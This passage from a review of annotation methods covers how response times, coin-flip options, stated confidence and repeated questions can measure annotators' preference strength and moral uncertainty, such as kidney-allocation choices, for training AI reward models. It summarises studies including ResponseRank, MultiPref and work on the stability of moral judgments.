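The proof covers a simplified network with one layer. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, ordinary logistic regression can recover a new person's preferences from enough choices without response times. The result therefore shows a limitation of this kind of network and doesn't prove that choices lack the necessary information.

### Averaging over anonymous annotators

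In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) address the opposite problem, a dataset in which every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They try to estimate the population's average preference strength, which votes alone can misrepresent. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators strongly favour A, with v = 2, the other 60 favour B less strongly, with v = −0.7, and all have b = 1.5. About 46 of the 100 will choose A, so a Bradley–Terry model will score B higher, even though the average drift is 0.38 in favour of A.

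Dividing the mean signed choice by the mean time doesn't fix this, because the mean signed choice is still negative. Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each signed choice by a weight that depends on its response time, and then take the average. They prove that only one smooth weighting gives the right answer for every mix of preferences. It favours fast answers heavily. With b = 1.5, the weights are:

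| Response time in seconds | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.006 |

The weights depend on b, which the method estimates from how often very fast answers occur in the same data. The estimate works because such answers are rarer when the boundary is farther away, as long as everyone has the same boundary.

An appendix covers the case where annotators have different boundaries. As the data grow, the estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population, so the least cautious annotators determine the weights for everybody. Suppose some annotators have b = 1.5 and others have b = 3, and one of the cautious annotators has v = 1. With the weights for b = 1.5, this person's answers would, on average, count as a preference of less than 0.2, so their preference would count for little because they were careful. Echenique and colleagues write that such differences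 are "not harmless", although the error is small if the boundaries are close together. They propose estimating a separate boundary for each group that the developer can observe, such as each type of task or annotation interface.

Reading time causes a similar problem. If an annotator decides in half a second but the recorded time includes a second of reading, the weight falls from 2.33 to 0.36. The appendix provides a correction for a delay that is the same for everyone. It leaves delays that vary between people or items to future work, although such delays are normal when annotators compare texts of different lengths. For long chatbot replies, it suggests including length as a feature that affects the drift.

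Besides synthetic data, Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated trade-off between money and delay with a target based on separate models of each participant. With 5,000 choices, their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, while the choice-only estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These correspond to angular errors of roughly 4 and 6.5 degrees. Response times therefore improved an estimate that was already close to the target, and the choices involved two numbers that participants could read at a glance.

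An average of this kind may also be the wrong target for moral questions. Echenique and colleagues defend it on utilitarian grounds, arguing that measuring strength of preference avoids the paradoxes that arise from combining rankings alone. But the weights give a snap judgment about the kidney patients hundreds of times the influence of one that took four seconds. Someone who thinks people should reflect before such choices may want slower judgments to count for more. Like a split vote, an average also can't distinguish a divided group from one in which everyone leans slightly towards A.

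### Ranking answers instead of measuring them

The methods described so far use exact response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times, and only among answers that are fair to compare.

First, the developer groups the comparisons by annotator, so that each answer is ranked only against others from the same person. The groups can be narrower, for example one annotator's answers about texts of similar length. Within each group, the developer sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest answer and treats this order as a ranking from strongest to weakest preference. Answers that took the same time go into separate rankings. Finally, the developer adds an artificial entry, the anchor, to the bottom of each ranking and fixes its score at 0.

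Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores reproduce these rankings. Each comparison enters with the gap between the chosen reply's score and the rejected reply's score. A standard model of rankings, called Plackett–Luce, gives the probability of an order by filling one place at a time. At each step, the chance that a comparison comes next is

e^(its gap) / (sum of e^(gap) over everything not yet placed, including the anchor).

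Suppose an annotator answered one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the reward model currently gives them reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The chance that the faster one ranks first is 5.47 / (5.47 + 1.65 + 1), or 0.67. The chance that the slower one then beats the anchor is 1.65 / (1.65 + 1), or 0.62. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these, 0.42. If the gaps were swapped, it would be 0.17, so training pushes the model to give the faster answer the larger gap. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases.

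The anchor encodes which reply the annotator chose, because every gap must be greater than 0, meaning the chosen reply should score higher than the rejected one. When a ranking contains only one comparison, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

Using ranks limits the effect of interruptions. If an annotator leaves for lunch, the answer becomes the slowest in its group whether lunch lasted ten minutes or an hour. Grouping also deals with caution, as long as each person's caution stays the same, because a stronger preference always shortens the mean time when b is fixed. It doesn't help when an annotator is more careful with some questions than others, as the participants who expected more information were.

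Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with 50 training comparisons and five groups that answered at different speeds. When a drift-diffusion model generated the response times, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores response times. With less noisy times, the advantage was about four percentage points. They also shuffled the times at random as a control. On the drift-diffusion data, this reduced ResponseRank's accuracy to 67.2%, well below Bradley–Terry's, so training on bad timing data can be worse than using none.

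### A test on real text comparisons

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies, each judged by four people from a pool of 227. It records the time spent on every annotation and whether the annotator's preference was "clear" or "slight". Kaufmann and colleagues used it to compare three signals of preference strength: response time, stated strength, and agreement between the four annotators. For training, they kept one randomly selected annotator's choice per pair. They repeated the experiment 30 times and tested the reward models on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which measure how well a reward model recognises better replies.

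| Signal used for the rankings | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Response time gave no useful signal. On RewardBench 2, ranking by time did no better than ranking at random and scored more than five points lower than ignoring time. On new pairs from MultiPref, the response-time model beat Bradley–Terry by 72.4% to 70.9%, but random rankings reached 72.2%, so the small gain came from the form of the loss, not the times.

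Stated strength added 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues note that self-reports are noisy and that annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear". As a result, a third of the comparisons had no counterpart with the other label to be ranked against.

Agreement added 3.0 points, and the model matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agreement score draws on all four annotators, while the other two signals come from the one person whose choice the model trained on. The agreement score also counts a slight preference as half a clear one, so it includes some stated strength of preference. It measures differences between people rather than any one person's doubt. Using the same scores as soft labels in an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss added only 0.5 points, which could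 again be due to chance.

Kaufmann and colleagues think response time may have failed because MultiPref timed the whole annotation. Besides choosing a reply, annotators rated how helpful, truthful and harmless the replies were, stated the strength of their preference and gave reasons. Someone who chose in two seconds and then wrote a careful justification would look very hesitant.

The correlations in the data fit this explanation. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05. Longer texts took more time and also divided people slightly more, so length accounted for much of the weak apparent link between response time and preference strength.

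Nobody has yet repeated the test with the same annotators and a simpler task, so we don't know whether a cleaner recording would have worked. Agreement is also an imperfect measure to check an individual's response time against, because an annotator can be quick and certain about a question that splits everyone else. When Rosas and colleagues timed only the moral judgment, response time tracked reported conflict better than it tracked agreement in MultiPref, but still weakly. The MultiPref pairs were also not chosen as moral questions, so the poor result for response time and the good result for agreement may not carry over to moral questions.

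### How to record response times

To get usable response times, a project has to plan for them before it collects labels. The most important step is to separate reading from deciding. An annotation site could do this much as Koop did, by showing both replies first and revealing the question and answer buttons only when the annotator clicks to continue. The separation won't be perfect, since an annotator who expects the usual question will start to decide while reading. The site should therefore record both the reading time and the deciding time, and it could vary the question from pair to pair so that annotators can't answer it in advance.

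Annotators should make their choice before they give ratings or reasons or answer questions about difficulty, all of which can follow on later, separately timed screens. If MultiPref had recorded a separate time for the choice, Kaufmann and colleagues could have checked their explanation directly.

The site should also log the length of each text, the item's position in the session, and every pause. A web page can detect when the annotator switches to another window, so the developer can subtract that time. Long periods without mouse or keyboard activity are harder to interpret, because the annotator may have stepped away or may be thinking hard, so it is safer to keep the answer and discard its time. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times, which limits the effect of unlogged pauses.

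An item's position in the session affects its response time because people speed up with practice. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, describe a consistent pattern in crowdsourced labelling, in which the time per item drops rapidly and then levels off. In their own data, from 44 students who labelled tweets about a US presidential debate, they analysed the early and late parts of each person's work separately. They also used median times because some annotators had occasional random spikes. If every annotator sees the items in the same order, the first few will look difficult regardless of their content. A project can avoid this by shuffling the order for each person and starting with practice items whose times are discarded.

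After that, the developer can compare each time with what is normal for the person. Response times have a long tail of slow answers, so analysts usually work with their logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. A regression can then predict each annotator's time from the length of the text and its position in the session. Suppose an annotator takes 40 seconds to decide on the kidney patients and spends 12 of them in another window. If the regression predicts 16 seconds for this person at this point, the remaining 28 seconds are 1.75 times the expected value, which is a fairer measure of hesitation than the original 40 seconds.

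The regression shouldn't remove everything that makes people slow to answer an item. If ten annotators all take longer than usual over the kidney question, that shared delay may indicate the kind of close call the project is looking for. When several people answer each item, the developer can estimate the shared delay and each person's additional delay separately, and keep both.

Finally, the log should show whether the annotator saw a suggestion from an AI system. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 annotators marked events in ambiguous surveillance videos and labelled them as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with suggestions that they could accept, edit or delete. The suggestions cut the mean time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and the reduction was the same after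 adjusting for video order, video length and differences between annotators. But 28% of the annotators were not faster with help, so a developer can't correct the times by adding a fixed percentage.

The suggestions also made annotators more consistent with one another. Gutiérrez and colleagues think annotators mainly agreed more about where each event started and ended, because the variety of labels hardly changed, but they don't rule out a subtler influence on the labels themselves. An annotator who accepts a suggested answer to a moral question in two seconds may be certain or may not have thought about it. Times from assisted and unassisted answers therefore belong in separate groups, and a project measuring hesitation should collect at least some answers without showing a suggestion.

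## Asking people how hard the choice was

Response time can't show why an annotator hesitated, so a project may also have to ask. Questions that seem equivalent can get very different answers. Suppose one kidney is available for two patients, aged 20 and 70 and otherwise alike, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. An annotator picks the younger patient and then answers five questions.

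| Question | Answer | The annotator's reason |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it to choose? | Very hard | The other patient will probably die |
| How sure are you? | Almost certain | The younger patient has far more life to lose |
| How much better is your choice? | Much better | Fifty years is a large difference |
| Do you need more information? | No | No likely fact would change the answer |
| Would you rather not decide? | Yes | A doctor should take the responsibility |

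The annotator has almost no doubt about who should get the kidney, but a developer who recorded only the difficulty would mistakenly treat this as a close call and soften the label.

People can also refuse to choose without being in doubt. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin used 22 scenarios on potentially taboo subjects to separate choices that people reject as repugnant from choices they find difficult or confusing. People found the taboo choices upsetting but easy to judge.

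### When people can flip a coin

McElfresh and colleagues tested what happens when people can decline to decide. They made up 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient from each pair. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%).

If people flip a coin only when the patients seem equal, the developer can count each flip as half a vote for each patient. If people who flip have the same preferences as everyone else, the developer can discard the flips. Neither method reproduced the choices people made when they had to pick a patient.

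| How the votes were counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choices | 83% |
| Coin flips split evenly | 77% |
| Coin flips discarded | 89% |

Both differences from the forced choices were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, which overstated the certainty.

The totals also give a rough estimate of how people who flipped the coin would have decided under a forced choice. If the groups differed only in whether they were offered the coin, about 195 of the 275 flips, or 71%, would have gone to the more popular patient. Many people who flip therefore lean one way, and a label of 0.5 would lose that information.

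In one pair, 54 of 60 people chose the same patient when they had to choose, but 35 of 62 flipped a coin when that was an option. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker if they must, but most would rather flip a coin. They may be sure that three drinks is slightly better than four and still think that a difference of one drink a week is no reason to let somebody die. Forced choices would turn their slight preference into a rule against the heavier drinker.

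### Why people flip

McElfresh and colleagues compared explanations for the flips in a second experiment, which gave each person 40 randomly generated pairs. After attention checks, the coin-flip group had 132 people, 106 of whom used the coin at least once.

The models assume that each person gives every patient a utility, a weighted sum of age, drinking and dependents. They then assign a score to each of the three answers (A, B or flip), and the chance of an answer is

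e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all three answers).

In the simplest model, people are more likely to flip when the two patients' utilities are close. The score for A is A's utility minus B's, the score for B is the reverse, and the score for flipping is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, a person flips 57% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.2 and 27% of the time when they differ by 2.

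In another model, people are more likely to flip a coin when both patients are strong candidates. The score for choosing a patient is that patient's utility, and the score for flipping is twice the lower utility, minus a threshold. With the same threshold and the same gap in utility, a person flips 14% of the time when the utilities are 0.2 and 0, and 55% of the time when they are 2.2 and 2.

The team fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and used it to predict the other 20. The last column below shows the median score on those predictions, converted into the probability that a model typically gave to the person's actual answer.

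| Model | People it predicted best | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flip when the patients are close | 29 | 43% |
| Flip when they are far apart | 11 | 41% |
| Flip when both are weak candidates | 8 | 41% |
| Flip when both are strong candidates | 22 | 44% |
| Flip unless one is better on every feature | 0 | 39% |
| Standard choice model | 5 | 41% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% |

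The assumption that people flip when the patients are close gave the best predictions for only 29 of the 106 people. The neural network was the best model for 30 people but did worse than guessing for the typical person, because it overfitted the 20 training answers. When a single model covered 100 people, the neural network had enough data to give the best predictions.

The results support the view that people flip for different reasons, but don't reliably identify any one person's reason. The main explanations differ by only a few percentage points, and with 20 test answers per person, chance must have determined which explanation ranked first for some people.

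Forced choices reveal even less about why someone would rather not choose. In a group of 132 people who did not have the option of flipping a coin, the model that assumed people would flip when differences were small predicted the answers as well as the model that assumed they would flip when differences were large. A project that wants to know people's reasons has to ask them.

### Stated strength and repeated answers

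Annotation projects more often ask how much better the chosen option is. If the answers are informative, people who judge the same options again should make the same choice more often when they first reported a strong preference than when they reported a slight one.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on personal information about them. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

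| First answer | Chose the same side again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.17, and that doesn't account for all the answers coming from only ten people. The scoring also slightly favours strong preferences, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change, and someone who first said "slightly better" was already close to that answer. None of the questions were chosen for their moral content, so people might be more or less consistent about moral choices such as kidney allocation.

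Even so, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" answers, which is a reason not to treat those answers as certain. Because of this inconsistency, the researchers evaluated their reward model only on "much better" pairs. This made the test cleaner, but a developer who wants to teach a model about close calls would need the pairs they left out. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment with MultiPref, using the stated strength of preferences improved the reward model so little that the gain could have been due to chance.

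### Confidence in moral choices

There is better evidence that confidence tracks how close a moral choice was. *Confidence in Moral Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people weighed profit for themselves against harm to themselves or to another person, and rated their confidence after each choice. In the first, 240 people made hypothetical choices about physical harm. In the second, 369 people made choices about monetary harm, with real incentives. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each person valued each option, and found that people were more confident when the options were further apart in value.

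Blame also affected confidence. When people could profit by harming somebody else, a larger profit raised their confidence less and a larger harm lowered it more. Two equally close choices can therefore get different ratings because one looks more blameworthy. This may matter less in annotation, where people usually judge between strangers and gain nothing from either answer.

Confidence also predicts whether people will reconsider. In *Metacognition in moral decisions* (2020), participants gave quick answers to moral dilemmas, rated how right each answer felt, and then had time to think again. The ratings predicted whether they changed their answers and how long they spent rethinking them.

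PsyPost's *neuroscientists link low self awareness to stronger brain reactions to moralized issues* reports that people chose faster between groups of protesters when the issues involved strong moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong. This held after the researchers controlled for how much participants supported the issues and how familiar they were with them. An annotator's quick answer may therefore reflect moral conviction as well as a large difference between the options.

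### Asking for a probability

A developer who wants a soft label could ask the annotator for one. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) did this with small, often ambiguous pictures of animals and vehicles. Their 248 participants named the most likely category for each picture and gave it a probability. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked any categories they thought were definitely wrong. If someone answered 70% truck and 20% car, the team spread the remaining 10% over the categories the person had not ruled out.

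Image classifiers trained on these soft labels from about six people per picture performed about as well as classifiers trained on hard labels from about 51. But a soft label took a median of 32 seconds and a hard label 1.8, so the six people spent 192 seconds in total on each picture, while the 51 people spent about 92. The extra time may be worthwhile for moral questions, because even 51 hard labels wouldn't show how unsure any one person was.

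A simpler question might do almost as well. Collins and colleagues also trained classifiers on just the two named categories, splitting the probability evenly between them. These classifiers did slightly worse, by less than the margin of error, and the team estimated that the simpler answers would take six people 77 seconds.

Their instructions would need to change for moral questions. They asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, which makes sense for a blurry picture. But an annotator who is certain that patient A should get the kidney may still expect 40 people in 100 to disagree, so the answer would mix the annotator's own doubt with disagreement between people.

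A stated 70% is also not necessarily a credence of 0.7. Collins and colleagues warn that "50%" may mean different things to different annotators. *Moral Bayesianism* examines the assumption that degrees of certainty in moral judgments behave like probabilities, and notes that philosophers have rarely tried to justify it directly. Suppose only one of two patients can be the right choice, and someone says they are 70% sure about patient A and later says they are 50% sure about patient B. Those numbers add up to 120%, so they can't both be probabilities.

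Asking how likely an answer is to be correct may also confuse people. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, asked people without philosophical training what it means to be unsure about a moral question. Most did not describe it as doubt about an objective fact. In the second of two studies, more than two thirds of the answers described it as doubt about one's own values or those of one's culture. Asking people how sure they are is safer, because those who see moral uncertainty this way can still answer.

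### Separating moral doubt from missing facts

Theisen and Markus Germar developed a questionnaire, the Moral Uncertainty Scale, to find out where a person's doubt comes from. They had 265 people describe a situation where they were unsure what was right and then rate a list of statements about it. The ratings fell into three groups. Two concerned facts, one covering missing information and the other unclear consequences. The third concerned how to judge the facts morally, with statements such as "Conflicting arguments come to my mind when judging this action".

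They then gave 402 people eight scenarios each and varied how certain the facts were and how strongly values conflicted. Uncertain facts mainly raised the scores for factual doubt, and conflicting values mainly raised the score for moral doubt. Each change also raised the other kind of score somewhat, because the statements partly measure how unsure a person is overall. Controlling for overall certainty separated the two kinds of doubt more clearly, so a project should ask people how sure they are as well as why they are unsure.

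Stating the facts in the question doesn't stop people from doubting them. In the experiments reported in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, most participants did not treat the outcomes described in moral dilemmas as certain. They were also less inclined to sacrifice someone when told that an outcome "will" happen than when told that its chance was "100%".

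### How self-reports go wrong

*A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (Calcagnì, Cao and colleagues, 2021) lists familiar problems with rating scales, including response biases, faking, and differences in how people use the categories. Two annotators who are equally unsure may rate their certainty at 60 and 80. A developer can correct for this by comparing each rating with the same person's other ratings, but that also removes real differences between doubtful people and confident ones.

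A few very easy questions would help distinguish people who are unsure from people who avoid the end of the scale. As an attention check, McElfresh and colleagues asked people to choose between a strong candidate for a kidney and a patient who had already died. Someone who picks the living patient but reports being 70% sure is probably avoiding the end of the scale.

People also judge their own doubt imperfectly. *Moral intuition, strength, and metacognition* (2023) argues that confidence in a moral intuition reflects how easily a person processed the situation. If so, people will be surer about a clearly written dilemma than about a clumsy version of it. In the dot-counting experiments in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, people were less confident when their decisions also affected others, although they were just as accurate. Most moral questions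 in training data concern other people, so some of the doubt annotators report may come from feeling responsible for others.

Other influences can raise or lower confidence without making anyone's reasons better or worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anger Speaks Louder?*, had 147 people discuss moral dilemmas with an AI assistant that always argued against their first choice. The assistant used the same words for everyone, but some people saw chat bubbles animated to look angry, which significantly shifted their certainty towards the opposite answer. Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021), in *Moral discourse boosts confidence in moral judgments*, found that discussing moral questions made people more confident, though many philosophers think disagreement should make them less confident. Annotators should therefore rate their certainty before they discuss an item or see an AI system's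 opinion.

Finally, annotators may report the doubt they think a conscientious person would have. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a decision-maker who had to sacrifice one deeply held value for another. Participants thought worse of someone who found this choice easy than of someone who found it hard, but the reverse was true when the choice was between such a value and money. So an annotator who is quite sure which patient should get the kidney may not want to say the choice was easy.

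### A recommended set of questions

The questions below are worded for the kidney patients and listed in the order to ask them.

| Question | Possible answers | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get the kidney? | A or B | Records which way a person leans, which a coin flip would hide |
| Leaving aside how painful the choice was, how sure are you about who should get it? | A slider from "certain it's A" through "completely torn" to "certain it's B" | Comes closest to a credence, and lets people say that the option they didn't choose is more likely to be right |
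| How much better is it for the patient you chose to get it? | Much, slightly or hardly at all | Separates a strong preference from a sure but slight one, as with three drinks and four |
| If you knew all the facts about these patients, would you still be unsure? | I'm not unsure, the facts would settle it, or I'd still be unsure | Separates factual doubt from moral uncertainty |
| Would you rather have left this to a coin flip or to someone else? | No, a coin flip or someone else, with a short reason | Records reluctance to decide without losing the choice |
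| How upsetting was it to choose? | Not at all to extremely | Gives people somewhere else to report distress, so that it affects the certainty rating less |

The list leaves out "How hard was it?" because the developer couldn't tell whether an answer of "very" came from doubt, missing facts, distress or a long text.

This exact set of questions is untested, so a project should try it on a small group first. McElfresh and colleagues offered the coin flip as an alternative to choosing, so people may answer the coin-flip question differently after they have made a choice. The instructions should say that sure and unsure answers are equally welcome, and pay shouldn't depend on which answer people give. To save time, annotators could answer the first two questions for every item and the other four for a random sample of items.

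## Asking the same person the same question again

A developer can also look for doubt by repeating a question instead of asking annotators to describe their uncertainty. If someone gives patient A the kidney on Monday and patient B on Thursday, that inconsistency doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale or whether they want to seem conscientious. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that checking for this is particularly valuable for subjective questions, because each person's answers should stay consistent even when people disagree with each other.

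Response stability is the share of times a person gives their more common answer when asked the same two-option question repeatedly. Someone who picks A eight times and B twice is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answers by flipping a coin will usually score higher, because one side tends to come up more often. A coin-flipper's stability averages 75% over two askings, 62% over ten and 59% over 20, so scores based on different numbers of askings aren't directly comparable.

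### How to repeat a question

Annotators who recognise a question may repeat their old answer from memory, or because they want to look consistent. The wish to look consistent is a greater risk for moral questions than for matters of taste. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but people see leaders who abandon a moral stance as hypocritical.

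Putting time or other work between the repeats makes annotators less likely to recognise the question. The annotators of *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about social influence on teenagers, labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, left gaps of five weeks to ten months between one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths. A disadvantage of long gaps is that they give the annotator more time to change their mind for good reasons.

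The expert divided each myth into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement across the expert's readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented them. This was one person doing a non-moral task, but the result suggests recording the parts of a judgment separately. An annotator might always pick out the same sentence in a chatbot's reply as the problem and still waver over whether it is acceptable.

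A project can also disguise repeated questions. Researchers who ask people to choose between kidney patients swap the patients' left and right positions and shuffle the order of their features, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names in their dilemmas. These changes should not alter any morally relevant fact. But shuffling may change the answer of an annotator who gives extra weight to whatever comes first, so the site should log each layout.

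Repeating only the hardest questions will make annotators look less consistent than they are on the whole dataset, so a project that wants to know how often they change their answers overall should pick repeats at random. It should also include some questions with obvious answers, because changed answers to those give an estimate of how often people misclick or stop paying attention.

### Ten sessions of kidney choices

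In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session. The team designed three of the six to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. In Study One, the patients differed in years of life gained, child dependents, drinking and past crimes, and each repeated pair appeared once per session. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight, and each repeated pair appeared twice per session.

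The team analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. The results for Study Two were:

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
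| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only one pair in Study One was truly controversial, with a 59% to 41% split, and its average stability was 89.7%.

Misclicks can't explain much of the wavering. People hardly ever changed their answers to the uncontroversial pairs, and when asked to confirm each choice in Study Two, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The participants were unusually persistent, since the analysis left out people who lost interest, so ordinary annotators may give less stable answers.

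Consistency varied widely between people around these averages. Depending on the controversial pair, between 15 and 23 participants chose the same patient every time, while three or four were less than 60% consistent, about what coin-flipping would produce. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs.

In the second controversial pair, patient A would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain twenty years and could work more hours, but had waited three years and had no dependents. A was underweight and B was obese. The answers split almost evenly. Average stability was 86%, but it would have been near 59% if everyone had been completely torn, so most people had fairly settled but conflicting views.

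The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how much of the split came from individuals wavering and how much from disagreement between people, which one answer per person could not show. Two answers from different people would differ about half the time, and two from the same person about a fifth of the time. Wavering therefore accounts for about two fifths of the variation in answers to this pair, and disagreement between people for the rest.

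*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar rates among 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

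### Changing sides on sacrificial dilemmas

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, each a choice between one life and five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle.

About half of the ratings changed at least slightly. Between 8% and 20% of people changed sides, depending on the dilemma, with an average of 14%. Those who changed sides moved 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small adjustment around the midpoint. A little over half of the participants changed sides on at least one dilemma, but few did so on more than two.

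These rates were measured differently from the 12% to 14% instability on the controversial kidney pairs, though the numbers look close. The kidney figure is the share of answers that differed from a person's usual answer over as many as 20 askings, while the dilemma figure is the share of people whose second answer contradicted their first. Measured the same way as the dilemmas, the kidney answers changed about 20% of the time, which matches the least stable dilemma.

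People also waver on moral questions other than far-fetched stories about killing. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared sacrificial dilemmas with the statements in two standard moral questionnaires and found that judgments of both were similarly stable on three measures.

### Whether the signals agree

If response time and wavering both reflect moral uncertainty, people should be slower on the questions where they waver. Boerstler and colleagues' clearest evidence for this comes from the controversial pairs in Study Two, where they compared answers that matched a person's usual choice with answers that didn't.

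| Controversial pair | Usual choice, mean seconds | Other choice, mean seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 12.4 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and on every pair the median response time was 6 seconds for usual choices and 8 seconds for the others. But the times varied so much that the differences in means were only about 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. A developer therefore couldn't reliably tell from one response time whether an annotator would repeat the answer.

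The comparison also pools different people. Someone who picks each patient half the time adds a lot to the last column, while someone who always picks the same patient adds nothing. The last column could therefore be slower because torn people take longer over both answers. Rare answers to trolley problems can likewise look slow when nobody spends extra time on them. The table supports a link between how close a choice is and how long it takes, but it doesn't show that a person slows down when they depart from their usual choice.

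Each person's average time on a pair is only weakly linked to their stability on it. Across the 156 combinations of person and controversial pair, the correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.05), so time accounted for less than 3% of the variation in stability. Study One showed no significant correlation. Some people are slow at everything, which may obscure the pattern, so Keswani and colleagues rescaled each person's times from that person's fastest answer to their slowest. In their model, stability was about eight percentage points lower at the slowest end of this range than at the fastest, after controlling for how close the choice was and how many features the person seemed to use.

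Boerstler and colleagues also grouped all the answers to repeated pairs by whether they took at least 3, 6 or 9 seconds. Stability was 93.0%, 92.8% and 92.1%, and the differences were not significant. This is good evidence that haste wasn't the main cause of wavering, but only weak evidence against a link between slowness and doubt, because the groups overlap and include the easy pairs, on which almost nobody wavered.

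Wavering correlated more strongly with the closeness of the choice than with time. The team used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate, from each person's choices, how much weight that person gave to each feature. They then scored both patients with those weights and took the difference. On the controversial pairs, this difference had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. The number of features that differed mattered much less. One uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and people were 99% stable on it.

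The researchers call a small difference in scores "difficulty", but they estimated it from people's choices rather than asking participants to rate it. The correlation is also partly circular if the weights came from all of a person's choices, including those on the repeated pairs, because changing answers on a pair pulls its estimated scores together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to the other pairs, and they still found that people wavered more on close choices. This supports wavering as a sign of a close call, but it doesn't show whether people who wavered would have said they felt unsure.

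### Resembling yourself more than other people

The six repeated pairs were a small part of each session. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and tested how often two models predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients. The figures below are for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
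|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Artificial person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Models of one person's different sessions agreed only about six points more often than models of different people, or about five points more often with logistic regression. Taken at face value, this means that a person's choices in one session predict their choices in another only slightly better than a stranger's choices do.

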